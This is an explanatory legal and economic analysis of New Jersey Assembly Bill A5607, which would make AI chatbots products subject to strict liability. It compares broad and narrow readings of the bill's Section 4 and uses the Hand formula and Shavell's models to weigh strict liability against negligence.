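# Strict product liability for AI chatbots under New Jersey bill A5607

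## The bill and the legal terms it uses

New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607 is a proposed state law on AI chatbots, which are programs that answer people in conversation, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Section 4 of the bill would declare chatbots to be products for the purposes of product liability, the branch of law under which people sue over faulty brakes or contaminated food. It would also make companies that provide chatbots liable for injuries to users even if the companies had taken all reasonable care. One committee of the lower house has approved the bill, but neither chamber has voted on it yet.

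### Where the bill stands

Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen introduced A5607 on 5 October 2026, with Anthony Angelozzi as co-sponsor, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, a report for *Newsweek*. Two weeks later, on 19 October, the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee approved it by five votes to one, with one abstention. Danielsen chairs that committee. The vote against came from Antwan McClellan and the abstention from Paul Kanitra, both Republicans, as Pizarro (2026), in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*, reported for the political news site *Insider NJ*. Carol Murphy, a Democrat, voted yes while admitting to "certain reservations". Pizarro also noted open questions about the bill's geographic scope, which is no small matter for software that people can use from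 anywhere. (The summary line on that story has the Assembly passing the bill. Only the committee had.)

A5607 is now before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews measures that affect the state's finances. The bill was presumably referred there because it would have the Attorney General write rules and pursue violations. Giella reported on 17 November that it was still in the committee. News coverage up to 6 December mentions no later vote, amendment or Senate companion bill, but reporters can easily miss a filing, so the legislature's bill page is a better guide.

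The Appropriations Committee can release the bill unchanged, amend it or take no action on it. If the committee releases it, the full Assembly would vote next. Passage requires 41 of 80 members in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate. If both houses pass the bill, Governor Mikie Sherrill could sign it, veto it outright or return it with proposed changes (a conditional veto). The wording of Section 4 could therefore change several times before it takes effect, if it ever does.

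Lawmakers have until the legislative term ends in January 2028 to act on A5607. The New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Legislative Last Date of Action for February 9, 2026* (2026) lists 2026 as the first annual session of the 222nd Legislature, and New Jersey lets unfinished bills carry over from a legislature's first year into its second.

Section 4 is part of a longer bill about privacy and safety, whose official statement Pizarro reprinted. Providers could not sell a user's chat logs (the user's messages and the chatbot's answers) and generally could not keep them for more than two years. The bill would limit how providers use the logs for advertising, profiling and training, and would require them to let users download their own logs. Providers would also have to assess their chatbots every month for risks of harm, then reduce those risks under rules that the Attorney General would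 write. Giella adds that providers could not present a chatbot's output as professional advice. Violations could lead to civil penalties and, for some duties, private lawsuits.

### The model bill behind it

A5607 follows the People-First Chatbot Bill, a template that three advocacy groups published in January 2026 for any state to adopt. The groups were the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit in Washington that works on privacy law; the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups; and Fairplay, which campaigns against the commercial exploitation of children. Kara Williams of EPIC, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation and Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay wrote the template. EPIC confirmed the connection to A5607 the day after the committee vote, and Williams testified for the bill at the October hearing.

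Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) wrote *People-First Chatbot Bill* as a model bill, a legislative text that leaves some choices to each state. Square brackets mark those choices, such as which official writes the rules and whether parental consent is required until age 13 or 18. The drafters reused language from enacted laws and pending bills where they could. They also wrote with litigation in mind, because industry groups had recently challenged other technology safety laws in court. Dozens of organisations endorsed the bill, including National Nurses United, the National Farmers Union and Oxfam America.

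The drafters treat chatbots as "products, not people", and compare a chatbot that harms someone to a charger that starts a fire or airbags that fail to deploy in a crash. The injuries they have in mind are often less tangible. EPIC's written testimony on A5607, which Giella quotes, cites harms including suicide and self-harm, financial scams, damaged reputations and unhealthy emotional attachment. The drafters' template protects adults as well as children. It covers any automated system that generates information in a way that simulates conversation, so it applies to a shop's customer-service bot as well as to ChatGPT.

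A5607 differs in places from the template by Winters and colleagues. The template would let providers keep chat logs for ten years, while A5607 would allow two. The liability provision is Section 7 in the template and Section 4 in A5607. The template is therefore good evidence of where A5607 came from, but somewhat weaker evidence of what any particular clause in the bill means.

In Illinois, Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced H.B. 5044, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, on 10 February 2026. According to EPIC (2026), which testified in favour of the bill, it draws only on the template's liability section. The Illinois General Assembly's (2026) synopsis describes almost the same rule, under which a provider is liable for injuries to users even if it took all reasonable care.

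Other states are also legislating on chatbots, though mostly by means other than strict product liability. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states this year. Giella writes that much of the proposed AI legislation concentrates on transparency, disclosure and specific protections. California's SB 243 and New York's AI Companion Models Law apply more narrowly, to chatbots that people use for company or emotional support.

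Another New Jersey bill, A5090, the GAI Accountability Act, has been in committee since its introduction in May 2026. It would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation on generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain kinds of harmful conduct, but it would give a defence to companies that had made reasonable efforts. Section 4 of A5607 would not give that defence, a difference that has long existed in tort law.

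### Tort, negligence, strict liability and defect

A tort is a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. The person who sues is the plaintiff, and the person or company sued is the defendant. No prosecutor takes part, and a defendant who loses pays damages rather than going to prison.

The plaintiff carries the burden of proof. Every tort has a set of elements, the facts that together make up the claim, and a plaintiff who fails to prove any one of them loses. The usual standard is the "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. This is much easier to meet than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but a plaintiff whose evidence leaves the matter evenly balanced has not met it.

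The elements depend on the kind of claim. Suppose a phone charger catches fire and burns its owner's hand, and she sues the manufacturer.

She might sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She would then have to prove that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonably careful manufacturer would have done, and that this failure caused her burn. The duty and the burn may be easy to show. The failure of care is harder to prove because she needs evidence from inside the company, such as what tests the engineers ran, what complaints had already come in, and how much the firm spent on inspection. Her negligence claim fails if the manufacturer took reasonable care.

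Strict liability does not depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care, so a manufacturer could not defeat a strict liability claim by showing that it had tested its product thoroughly. Courts long limited strict liability to a few especially dangerous things, such as wild animals and explosives, but during the twentieth century American courts extended it to businesses that make and sell products. The New Jersey Products Liability Act of 1987 (NJPLA) now governs most claims in the state for harm caused by products.

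What counts as a product therefore matters. A product is ordinarily a thing that a business makes and puts on the market, whereas a service is work that someone does for a customer. The charger is a product, but an electrician who miswires the socket behind it has performed a service, and the owner would generally have to prove negligence to recover damages from the electrician. Giella notes that AI companies generally describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools. That choice of words has legal consequences. In discussing the Illinois bill, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, also contrasts a product under strict liability with "a mere service".

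The last term, defect, means a fault in a product's making, design or warnings that makes it not reasonably safe. A fault in making might be a crushed wire in the owner's charger when it left the factory, although every other charger of that model was sound. A fault in design might be the lack of a cut-off to stop the whole model from overheating. A fault in warnings might be a charger that is safe on a table but dangerous under a pillow, with no warning of this on the box.

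In an ordinary product case under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, but she still has to prove a defect. For example, if she was burned after stripping a charger's cable and splicing it to a lamp, she would have no claim, because nothing was wrong with the charger when she bought it. When a charger catches fire in normal use, a defect is often easy to prove, because sound chargers do not catch fire and a court may let a jury infer a defect from the fire itself.

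Defects are harder to identify in a chatbot. If a user becomes depressed over several months of nightly conversations with one, the conversations may well have contributed to the illness, but that does not identify a fault in the design or a warning that the provider should have given. If the user has to prove a defect, the case will probably need expert witnesses and a close look at how the chatbot works. If the user only has to prove that using the chatbot caused the illness, the case is much simpler and the provider's potential liability is much larger. Giella reports that A5607 would bring a stricter standard and make it easier for harmed users to sue, but does not say whether they would still have to prove a defect, which depends on the wording of Section 4.

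## What Section 4 says and two ways to read it

Section 4 contains four rules. A chatbot provider would have a duty to ensure that the use of its chatbot does not injure a user. It would be liable for injuries even if it had taken all reasonable care, and even if it had no direct dealings with the user. Chatbots would also count as products in product liability actions.

Three documents give the wording. The bill's official statement, which Pizarro reprinted, summarises the duty and the product clause. Giella quotes the duty and paraphrases the clauses about care and distribution. Section 7 of the template by Winters and colleagues has the fullest wording of all four rules. A5607 may differ from its template by a word or two, and that difference could decide cases, so each quotation below shows only the wording of the document named with it.

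### The four clauses

In Giella's quotation, providers would owe users a "duty to ensure that use of their chatbots does not cause injury". The word "ensure" matters because under negligence, a shopkeeper who mops up spills promptly has done her duty even if a customer slips, but she would breach a duty to ensure that nobody slips as soon as somebody did. The template's version of the duty doesn't limit whose injury counts. New Jersey's version adds "to a user" after "injury", so the duty matches the clause on liability.

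In the template, that clause makes a provider liable for "any injury" that a user suffers because of the chatbot. Care is no defence, since the rule applies even to a provider that "exercised all reasonable care" in designing and distributing it.

The provider would also be liable if it "did not directly distribute the chatbot to the user" and had no contract with them. Many people reach a chatbot through another company's website or app, and this clause would let them sue the firm that built the chatbot. The idea is old in product law. Courts once allowed warranty claims over faulty goods only by the buyer against the direct seller, but New Jersey's Supreme Court dropped that limit in 1960, in a case about a car whose steering failed.

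The template's last clause reads, "Chatbots are products for the purposes of product liability actions." The official statement on A5607 uses almost the same words. This wording would most clearly stop a provider from arguing that its chatbot is a service. It may also apply all existing product liability law to chatbots, including the requirement of a defect, which would be a much larger effect. Most of the uncertainty about Section 4 comes from reading this clause together with the words "any injury".

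### Chatbot, user and injury

Winters and colleagues define 18 terms in the template. They define a chatbot as any "artificial intelligence, algorithmic, or automated system" that generates text, audio, images or video "in a manner that simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation". An automated system can qualify without being AI, so the definition covers the older scripted bots that some banks and phone companies still use.

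NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, testified against the Illinois bill, which has nearly the same definition. It argued that the definition could cover a Google results page, the description of a Spotify playlist or a spoken direction from a GPS device. These examples are unconvincing. A playlist description, for example, does not simulate a conversation. A search engine that answers follow-up questions would probably meet the definition.

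A chatbot provider is "any person creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot", which covers many businesses besides AI developers.

A user is "any natural person, regardless of age". "Natural person" excludes companies, so a firm that lost money by following a chatbot's advice would have no claim as a user. Oddly, the definition also does not require the person to have used the chatbot. Read literally, if a customer talked with a chatbot for months and then attacked someone, the victim would be a "user". EPIC's written testimony on A5607, which Giella quotes, does list violence against others among the harms of chatbots. Even so, a court might be reluctant to call someone a user of a chatbot she had never used.

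Neither the template nor the Illinois bill defines "injury", and the official statement on A5607 mentions no definition. Courts give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, which certainly covers a physical wound but may not cover depression or lost savings.

The drafters left a few hints about what counts as an injury. In the highlights of another version of the template, Winters and colleagues list "death, psychiatric injury, compulsive use, and emotional dependence in minors" as harms that providers should design against. They evidently regard psychiatric harm as a kind of injury, but it is unclear from the list whether compulsive use is one too. The template also treats any breach of its privacy or disclosure rules as an "injury in fact", meaning the harm a person must have suffered to sue in federal court, but has no similar provision for the liability section. The Attorney General would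 also write rules describing the risks of harm that providers must assess, and courts might borrow from those rules.

### The broad reading

On the broad reading, a user need prove only that using the chatbot caused an injury. The argument has four premises:

1. A provider is liable for "any injury" that it caused a user through the use of its chatbot.

2. Neither the duty nor the liability clause mentions a defect, and nothing qualifies the word "any".

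3. The provider is liable even if it took all reasonable care, so good design and thorough testing are no answer to the claim.

4. A court should not add a requirement that the legislature left out.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man that a wild mushroom is safe to eat, and the mushroom poisons him. On the broad reading, he would have to prove that the conversation took place and that it led to his poisoning. He would not have to explain why the chatbot got the answer wrong or show that a different design would have done better.

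Suppose a chatbot gives a woman a good bread recipe and she burns her arm on the oven door. She used the chatbot, and without it she would not have been baking. Under the broad reading, the provider would have to argue that the recipe is too remote from the burn to count as its legal cause. The provider would probably win, but under the narrow reading it would not need that argument, because nothing was wrong with the chatbot.

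Opponents of the Illinois bill read its similar wording broadly. NetChoice told Illinois legislators that the bill "eliminates the fault requirement entirely" and amounts to "absolute responsibility for uncontrollable harms". It also objected that the bill does not clearly define when a provider causes an injury through the use of its chatbot. Under NetChoice's reading, a provider could be liable to a user who misused the system, ignored its warnings or was harmed for reasons unrelated to its design.

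A trade group's description of a bill it opposes is weak evidence of what the words mean. The group has an incentive to make the bill sound alarming, and if the bill passed, its members would argue in court for the narrow reading. For this reason, courts give little weight to opponents' accounts of a law.

A better argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one seems to make part of Section 4 redundant, which courts try to avoid when they interpret a statute. New Jersey law already makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and lets people sue manufacturers they have no contract with. If Section 4 merely put chatbots under that law, the product clause would be enough by itself.

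One reply is that the drafters wrote the template for every state. A few states, including North Carolina and Virginia, do not have strict product liability, so clauses that repeat settled law in New Jersey would change the law in those states. The other reply is that the broad reading also makes part of the bill redundant. If a user can recover for any injury without proving a defect, it is hard to see why the bill would need to call chatbots products.

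### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, a user would still have to prove a defect under the NJPLA. This argument also has four premises:

1. Section 4 makes chatbots products for the purposes of a product liability action.

2. "Product liability action" is a defined term in New Jersey. Under the NJPLA it means any claim for harm caused by a product, whatever the legal theory behind the claim, except a claim for breach of an express warranty.

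3. In such an action, the NJPLA makes a manufacturer or seller liable only if the claimant proves that the product was not reasonably safe because of a fault in its making, warnings or design.

4. Section 4 rules out two answers that a provider might give, that it took reasonable care and that it had no dealings with the user. It does not rule out the answer that the chatbot was not defective.

The second premise distinguishes New Jersey from a state where "product liability action" is only a loose description, because New Jersey courts enforce the definition. In 2007 the state's Supreme Court considered claims by towns and counties seeking to make paint manufacturers pay for the effects of lead paint. The plaintiffs had framed their case as public nuisance, a different tort, but the court treated it as a product claim in substance and applied the NJPLA. A provider would ask a court to treat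 a Section 4 claim the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the towns and counties relied on the common law (law made by judges in their decisions), while a chatbot user would rely on a newer statute.

The history of the wording supports the fourth premise. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements. Section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, is the most influential statement of strict product liability in the United States. Under it, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user is liable for the resulting physical harm. The rule applies even if the seller "has exercised all possible care in the preparation and sale of his product", and even if the user did not buy the product from the seller or have a contract with them.

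Section 4 resembles the template too closely for coincidence. Both texts state a rule of liability and then name, in the same order, two circumstances that do not defeat it. The drafters changed "all possible care" to "all reasonable care" and "preparation and sale" to "design and distribution". A judge who recognised the source might conclude that Section 4 imposes the familiar kind of strict liability, for which a plaintiff has always had to prove a defect.

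The same comparison also supports the other reading. The opening words of Section 402A require a defect, but the template has "any injury" in the corresponding place. Drafters adapting the text phrase by phrase would surely have noticed that they had left out its central condition. They may have omitted it deliberately or thought that the product clause supplied it, and the text is compatible with both explanations.

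New Jersey's dog-bite statute expressly removes an element that victims generally had to prove at common law, which was that the owner knew the dog was dangerous. The statute makes the owner liable regardless of whether the dog had been vicious before or the owner knew of it. If Section 4 followed that pattern, it would make providers liable "whether or not the chatbot was defective". No published wording of the bill contains such a phrase.

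A procedural point also favours the narrow reading. Winters and colleagues give users an express right to sue over breaches of the template's privacy and transparency sections, but not over the liability section. The official statement on A5607 similarly describes a right to sue over "a violation of certain provisions", without listing them. If the liability section creates no right to sue of its own, an injured user would have to bring an ordinary product liability action, which the NJPLA would govern. A user's lawyer would answer that a law making a company "liable" for a person's injury must let that person sue, since otherwise the word would mean nothing. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on an implied right to sue, when the drafters stated that right expressly for other sections.

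### Existing claims and defences

Under section 6(2) of the template, nothing in the act "preempts or otherwise affects any right, claim, remedy, presumption, or defense" that is otherwise available. (To preempt a law is to override it.) A provider could argue that this clause preserves all existing product liability law, including the requirement that the product be defective.

The argument is weaker than it seems. A missing defect is a gap in the plaintiff's case, not strictly a defence, and a clause that preserves defences does not obviously preserve the elements of a claim. The examples in section 6(2) are anti-discrimination, consumer protection, labour and civil rights laws, which mainly protect individuals against businesses and employers, so the drafters' main worry was presumably that companies would use the new act to block older claims. Winters and colleagues write in their introduction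 that the bill "complements existing authorities", among which they list product liability and negligence. But a law can complement product liability either by extending it to chatbots or by adding a separate, stricter rule.

The clause would more clearly preserve true defences, such as the argument that a user sued too late. These would survive on either reading, so even the broad reading would not make a provider liable every time a chatbot caused an injury.

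A5607 may or may not keep section 6(2). The official statement does not mention such a clause, though summaries often omit such provisions. New Jersey's version rearranges the template's sections and may have dropped some of them. If the clause is gone, providers would lose a useful argument but probably not the defences themselves, because courts do not usually assume that a legislature has abolished a defence it did not mention.

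### Accounts by the sponsor and the drafters

When judges find a statute ambiguous, they often look at what its sponsors said about it. Danielsen sponsored A5607 and chaired the hearing on it, so his description should carry some weight. According to Pizarro, Danielsen told the committee that the bill was "explicitly making it a product under the liability framework". This sounds like the narrow reading, because "the liability framework" most naturally means the existing one. But Danielsen also described the bill as ensuring that providers are "taking care not to cause injury". That is the language of negligence, and it fits neither reading, because Section 4 applies even to providers who took care. He was speaking with little or no preparation, so a court would be unwise to rely much on his exact words.

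The official statement is more formal and slightly favors the narrow reading. It puts the product clause first and joins the duty to it in a single sentence, which suggests that they belong to one scheme. It also leaves out the words "any injury", on which the broad reading depends.

EPIC, which helped to write the template, has described the rule without choosing between the readings. Its account of the Illinois bill says that chatbots would be products under product liability law and that providers could be "strictly liable for harms their chatbots cause". The first part suggests that existing law would apply, while the second doesn't mention a defect. But lawyers often shorten "strict liability for defective products" to "strict liability", so the omission may mean nothing. A summary from The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, which EPIC republished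 in November, is similarly neutral. It says A5607 would "expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims".

### The Illinois bill

Illinois H.B. 5044 is the bill most similar to Section 4, but its wording differs. The Illinois General Assembly's text treats chatbots as products "for the purpose of strict liability as other product liability actions". This ungrammatical phrase presumably means that strict liability for chatbots should work as it does for other products. Illinois courts require a defect in those cases, so the phrase favours the narrow reading of the Illinois bill. Some doubt remains because the next subsection still makes a provider liable for "any injury it causes a user". NetChoice had access to both passages and still read the bill broadly.

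A New Jersey court could draw opposite conclusions from this, neither of which deserves much confidence. It might reason that both bills come from one template and that Illinois only made explicit what the template was meant to say. Or it might reason that New Jersey's sponsors chose not to borrow the Illinois phrase, which had been public for eight months. The second conclusion requires that someone in New Jersey compared the two bills, and there is no sign that anyone did.

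The Illinois bill also gives any user harmed under it an express right to sue in state or federal court for damages, court orders and legal fees. The Illinois drafters added that right to the template, which somewhat supports the view that the liability section does not clearly create one by itself.

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) page records that the House sent H.B. 5044 back to the Rules Committee on 27 March under Rule 19(a), which covers bills that miss a committee deadline. The House's civil judiciary committee still held a hearing on the bill after that. NetChoice submitted its testimony on 1 May, and Williams testified in support three days later, but EPIC's account of the hearing mentions no vote. The bill will lapse if it does not pass both chambers before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027. Because it has not become law, no Illinois court has interpreted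 its wording, and New Jersey judges would have no Illinois decision to follow.

### How a court would choose

New Jersey courts start with the words of a statute and, if those are clear, apply them without looking further. If the words are ambiguous, courts turn to evidence of what the legislature intended, such as official statements and committee records, and to presumptions about how legislatures normally act.

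An injured user would want the case to end at the first step. "Any injury" is plain English, and *DiProspero v. Penn*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 2005, would be a good precedent. Under an earlier statute, courts had required people hurt in certain car accidents to prove that the injury had seriously affected their lives. The legislature then passed a new statute that did not mention this requirement, and the Supreme Court refused to read it into the new law. A user could argue that courts should likewise not read the missing word "defect" into Section 4.

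The provider would answer that the car insurance law replaced its predecessor, whereas Section 4 would operate alongside the NJPLA. A court would then have to reconcile the two statutes, and the NJPLA requires a defect in every product liability action. On that view, "any injury" is unclear when read with the product clause, so the court has to turn to the presumptions.

The most important of these is that a legislature must be clear if it wants to overturn a settled common-law rule. New Jersey judges developed the requirement of a defect as a common-law rule before 1987, so silence is unlikely to abolish it. Because the NJPLA has since put the requirement into a statute, a related presumption also applies. Courts do not find that a new statute has silently repealed part of an old one if they can give effect to both. Here they could do so by holding that Section 4 brings chatbots under the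 NJPLA, removes any doubt about care and contracts, and leaves the rest of the act alone.

The user can also cite presumptions. A later, more specific law normally prevails over an earlier, more general one, and Section 4 would be later and more specific than the NJPLA. Courts also give a generous reading to laws that protect injured people. But the rule about later laws matters only when two statutes truly conflict, and the provider's argument is that these do not.

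A judge would probably also consider the consequences of the broad reading. According to the official statement, a provider would owe a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation of the bill. If any injury to a user breaches the duty in Section 4, the Attorney General could arguably seek that penalty from a company whose chatbot had no defect and whose staff had done nothing wrong. Legislatures sometimes punish blameless conduct, but courts expect them to do so explicitly.

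The narrow reading therefore seems more likely, but not by much. It rests mainly on the defined term "product liability action" and on the presumptions against reading a statute to change existing law without saying so. The broad reading fits the words "any injury" more naturally, and a judge who thought those words clear would have sound authority for relying on them alone.

Courts could take years to settle whether a plaintiff must prove a defect. A provider would probably raise the question early, by asking the court to dismiss a complaint that did not allege one. A careful plaintiff would avoid that motion by alleging a defect and arguing in the alternative that none was necessary. If the jury then found a defect, no court would need to decide whether the plaintiff could have won without one.

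The legislature could settle the matter much sooner by amending the bill. It could adopt the narrow reading by making providers liable for injuries "caused by a defect in the chatbot," or the broad one by adding "whether or not the chatbot is defective."

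## How strict liability differs from negligence

What an injured user has to prove depends on the legal rule. In a negligence case, the main dispute is over how the company behaved. The narrow reading of Section 4 requires a defect, so the dispute is over the condition of the chatbot. The broad reading requires only an injury from using the chatbot, so the dispute is over causation alone.

### What the user would have to prove

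| | Negligence | Section 4, narrow reading | Section 4, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The provider owed the user reasonable care | Statute supplies the duty | Statute supplies the duty |
| Fault | The provider took less than reasonable care | The chatbot was not reasonably safe in its making, design or warnings | None |
| Causation | The lack of care caused the injury | The defect caused the injury | Use of the chatbot caused the injury |
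| Injury | The user suffered harm that the law compensates | Same | Same |
| Decisive evidence | What the provider knew, tested and decided | How the chatbot behaves and what safer designs were possible | The chat log, medical records and the user's history |

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood thinner. The chatbot tells her she can, and she is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

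In a negligence suit, her lawyers would search the provider's internal records for signs of carelessness, and the provider would use its records to show that it had been careful. If the provider had tested the chatbot on thousands of drug questions, hired pharmacists to check the answers and fixed the errors they found, it might well win, even though the answer she received was wrong and dangerous.

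On the narrow reading, good records would not protect the provider from liability, because a careful company can still release a defective product. Nor would a company that tested nothing be liable if its chatbot happened to be reasonably safe. The plaintiff's experts would therefore examine the chatbot itself. They might ask it the same question a thousand times to see how often it gets the answer wrong, then show that checking a database of drug interactions would have prevented most of the errors. The provider's files would still help her, since a memo rejecting such a database would be good evidence that a safer design was possible.

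On the broad reading, she would have to prove only that the answer led to her bleeding, so the provider's tests would be irrelevant. The provider would argue instead that she would have taken the painkiller anyway, or that the bleeding had another cause.

To prove causation in negligence, the woman must show that reasonable care would have prevented her injury. If a reasonable provider would have run more tests, but those tests would have missed this pair of drugs, she loses. On the broad reading of the bill, that gap in her evidence would not defeat her claim.

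A New Jersey user could not simply choose whichever of negligence and strict liability is easier to prove. Because the NJPLA applies whatever the legal theory, the state's courts generally do not allow a separate negligence claim for harm caused by a product. If chatbots became products, a provider could argue that the user's negligence claim had merged into the statutory one. On the narrow reading, Section 4 might therefore replace one burden of proof with another instead of giving users an additional way to win. The template's clause preserving existing claims might still allow the negligence claim, if A5607 has kept that clause.

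### The Hand formula

Courts usually let juries decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. The best-known attempt at a more exact test comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947).

The case concerned a barge, the *Anna C*, that was moored at a Manhattan pier in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines badly, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody knew it was leaking, so it sank.

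The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless in leaving it unattended. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand applied the formula without numbers. He observed that barges were constantly moving in a crowded wartime harbour, and concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The formula began as a test of the injured party's own care, though lawyers now apply it mostly to defendants. New Jersey courts do not have to follow it, and few juries do the arithmetic, but it is a useful model of what reasonable care requires.

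Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use. The modern version usually compares the cost of each individual precaution with the additional harm it would prevent.

### A worked example

Without safeguards, a hypothetical chatbot with 1 million users causes ten injuries a year, each resulting in $2 million of harm. Safeguard A costs $4 million a year and prevents six of the injuries. Safeguard B costs $10 million more and prevents one more injury.

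| | No safeguards | A only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of safeguards | $0 | $4 million | $14 million |
| Remaining injuries | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Loss from those injuries | $20 million | $8 million | $6 million |
| Total cost | $20 million | $12 million | $20 million |

Under the Hand formula, reasonable care includes safeguard A, which costs $4 million and prevents $12 million of harm, but not safeguard B, which costs $10 million and prevents $2 million of harm. A court that assessed the two as a package would find that they cost $14 million and prevent $14 million of harm, and would miss that only A is worth its cost.

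Under negligence, the provider would buy A for $4 million, because otherwise it would owe $12 million for the injuries that A would have prevented. It would owe nothing for the remaining $8 million of harm, which users would bear.

On the broad reading, the provider would pay for every injury. It would still buy A but have no reason to buy B, because compensating one more injured user costs $2 million and preventing the injury costs $10 million. Its total bill would be $12 million. Stricter liability would not reduce the number of people this chatbot injures, but they would all be compensated.

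On the narrow reading, the result depends on whether the chatbot is defective without B. If B is expensive enough that omitting it is not a defect, the provider spends $4 million and users bear $8 million, as under negligence. This outcome is more likely because New Jersey's test for design defects considers a safer design's practicality and cost.

These results also depend on the number of users. At the same rate of injury, B prevents $2 of harm per user each year. Software often costs roughly the same however many people use it. If B costs a fixed $10 million, it becomes worth buying above 5 million users, and negligence law would then require it. A becomes worth buying at about 333,000 users. A large provider could therefore be negligent for omitting a safeguard that a start-up could reasonably do without.

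### How liability changes the amount of use

Strict liability and negligence can lead to the same level of care and still have different effects. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains this by distinguishing how carefully someone does a thing from how much of it they do. A driver who is always careful will still hit a pedestrian occasionally, and more often if she drives more. She never pays for those accidents under negligence, so she has no financial reason to drive less. Under strict liability she pays for all of them, so she will skip trips that are not worth the risk to other people.

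*Negligence and Insufficient Activity* notes that courts examine a driver's speed but not whether her mileage was socially desirable. They could in theory treat excessive driving as careless, but Shavell argues that they don't because judges are poorly placed to decide how many miles a person ought to drive. Courts would have the same trouble with chatbots, since a jury can decide whether a filter for self-harm conversations was adequate but can hardly decide whether a company should have had 600,000 users instead of a million.

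Unlike a pedestrian and a driver, who are strangers, a chatbot's users are its provider's customers, so they can consider the risk when they decide whether to use it. Shavell treats harm to customers separately from harm to strangers. Let x be the seller's level of care, c(x) the cost of producing one unit of the product and l(x) the expected loss from accidents per unit. The best level of care minimises c(x) + l(x).

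Under strict liability, the seller pays for both care and accident losses, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes their sum. In a competitive market, the price then equals the cost of care plus the expected accident losses. Under negligence, the seller also takes due care, but the price covers only the cost of care, and the customer bears the losses. Customers who know the risk count those losses as part of the cost and buy the same amount under either rule. Under negligence, customers who underestimate the risk buy too much, and those who overestimate it buy too little.

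In the example, safeguard A costs $4 per user and the remaining injuries cost $8. Ignoring the chatbot's other costs, the price would be $12 a year under strict liability and $4 under negligence, where users would also bear the $8 risk themselves. A man who values the chatbot at $9 a year and puts the risk at only $1 would sign up under negligence, because he thinks the chatbot costs him $5 when it really costs $12. Under strict liability, the price would deter him. A more nervous user might value the chatbot at $15 and put the risk at $20. Under negligence, she would avoid a chatbot that would be good for her. Under strict liability, she would pay $12 and use it, knowing that the provider will compensate her for any injury.

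In this model, strict liability leads to the right amount of use regardless of what customers believe about the risk, while negligence does so only if they know at least the average risk. Hardly anyone knows how often a chatbot causes a psychiatric injury, so strict liability works better than negligence on this point in the model.

Chatbots are very common, and Giella cites a Rutgers University study in which 57 percent of New Jersey residents had used ChatGPT at least once. This popularity would not take chatbots outside Section 4, because product liability also covers common products such as cars and medicines. Popularity would matter if Section 4 relied on the older kind of strict liability, for dangerous activities such as blasting, which courts generally confine to uncommon activities. Shavell (2018) opposes that restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon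 Activities*.

Shavell's argument applies to anything courts leave out when they judge whether a firm took enough care, and one of his examples is how much research the firm does into safety technology. Suppose research costing $3 million a year would produce a cheap safeguard that prevents three of the four remaining injuries. On the broad reading, the provider would save $6 million in compensation, so it would pay for the research. Under negligence, it already owes nothing for those injuries, and if the research succeeded, it might have to buy the safeguard. Shavell makes the point about firms that injure strangers, but it also holds for users who cannot tell a safer chatbot from a more dangerous one. This may be the best economic argument for the broad reading, because the methods for making chatbots safe are still immature.

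### Where the model fails for chatbots

Shavell assumes that people are neutral about risk, that lawsuits cost nothing, that markets are competitive and that courts judge care correctly. He knew these were simplifications and accepted that growth in product liability might be undesirable if it caused too many expensive disputes. Several of the assumptions are doubtful for chatbots.

Juries will sometimes misjudge whether a provider took enough care, particularly when the evidence is about how to train a language model. If a jury wrongly excused a provider for omitting A, other providers would learn that they could save $4 million by omitting it too, and six more people per million users would be hurt each year. The opposite mistake does less damage in this example. If juries wrongly required B, the provider would still not buy it, because paying for all four remaining injuries would bring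 its total to $12 million, compared with $14 million for both safeguards. It would keep losing negligence cases, and as Shavell points out, such a defendant is in effect strictly liable.

Under the broad reading, juries would not have to decide whether the provider took reasonable care, but they would still have to decide whether the chatbot caused the harm, which may be harder. Among a million users, tens of thousands would have depression in any given year even without the chatbot. If juries wrongly blamed the chatbot for ten of those cases, at $2 million each, the provider's costs would rise by $20 per user. Some people would then give up a chatbot that was helping them.

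Lawsuits are also expensive, and many injured people never sue. On the broad reading, A saves the provider $12 million only if all six users it protects would otherwise have sued and won. If fewer than a third would have done so, A costs more than it saves, and a provider that cared only about money would not buy it.

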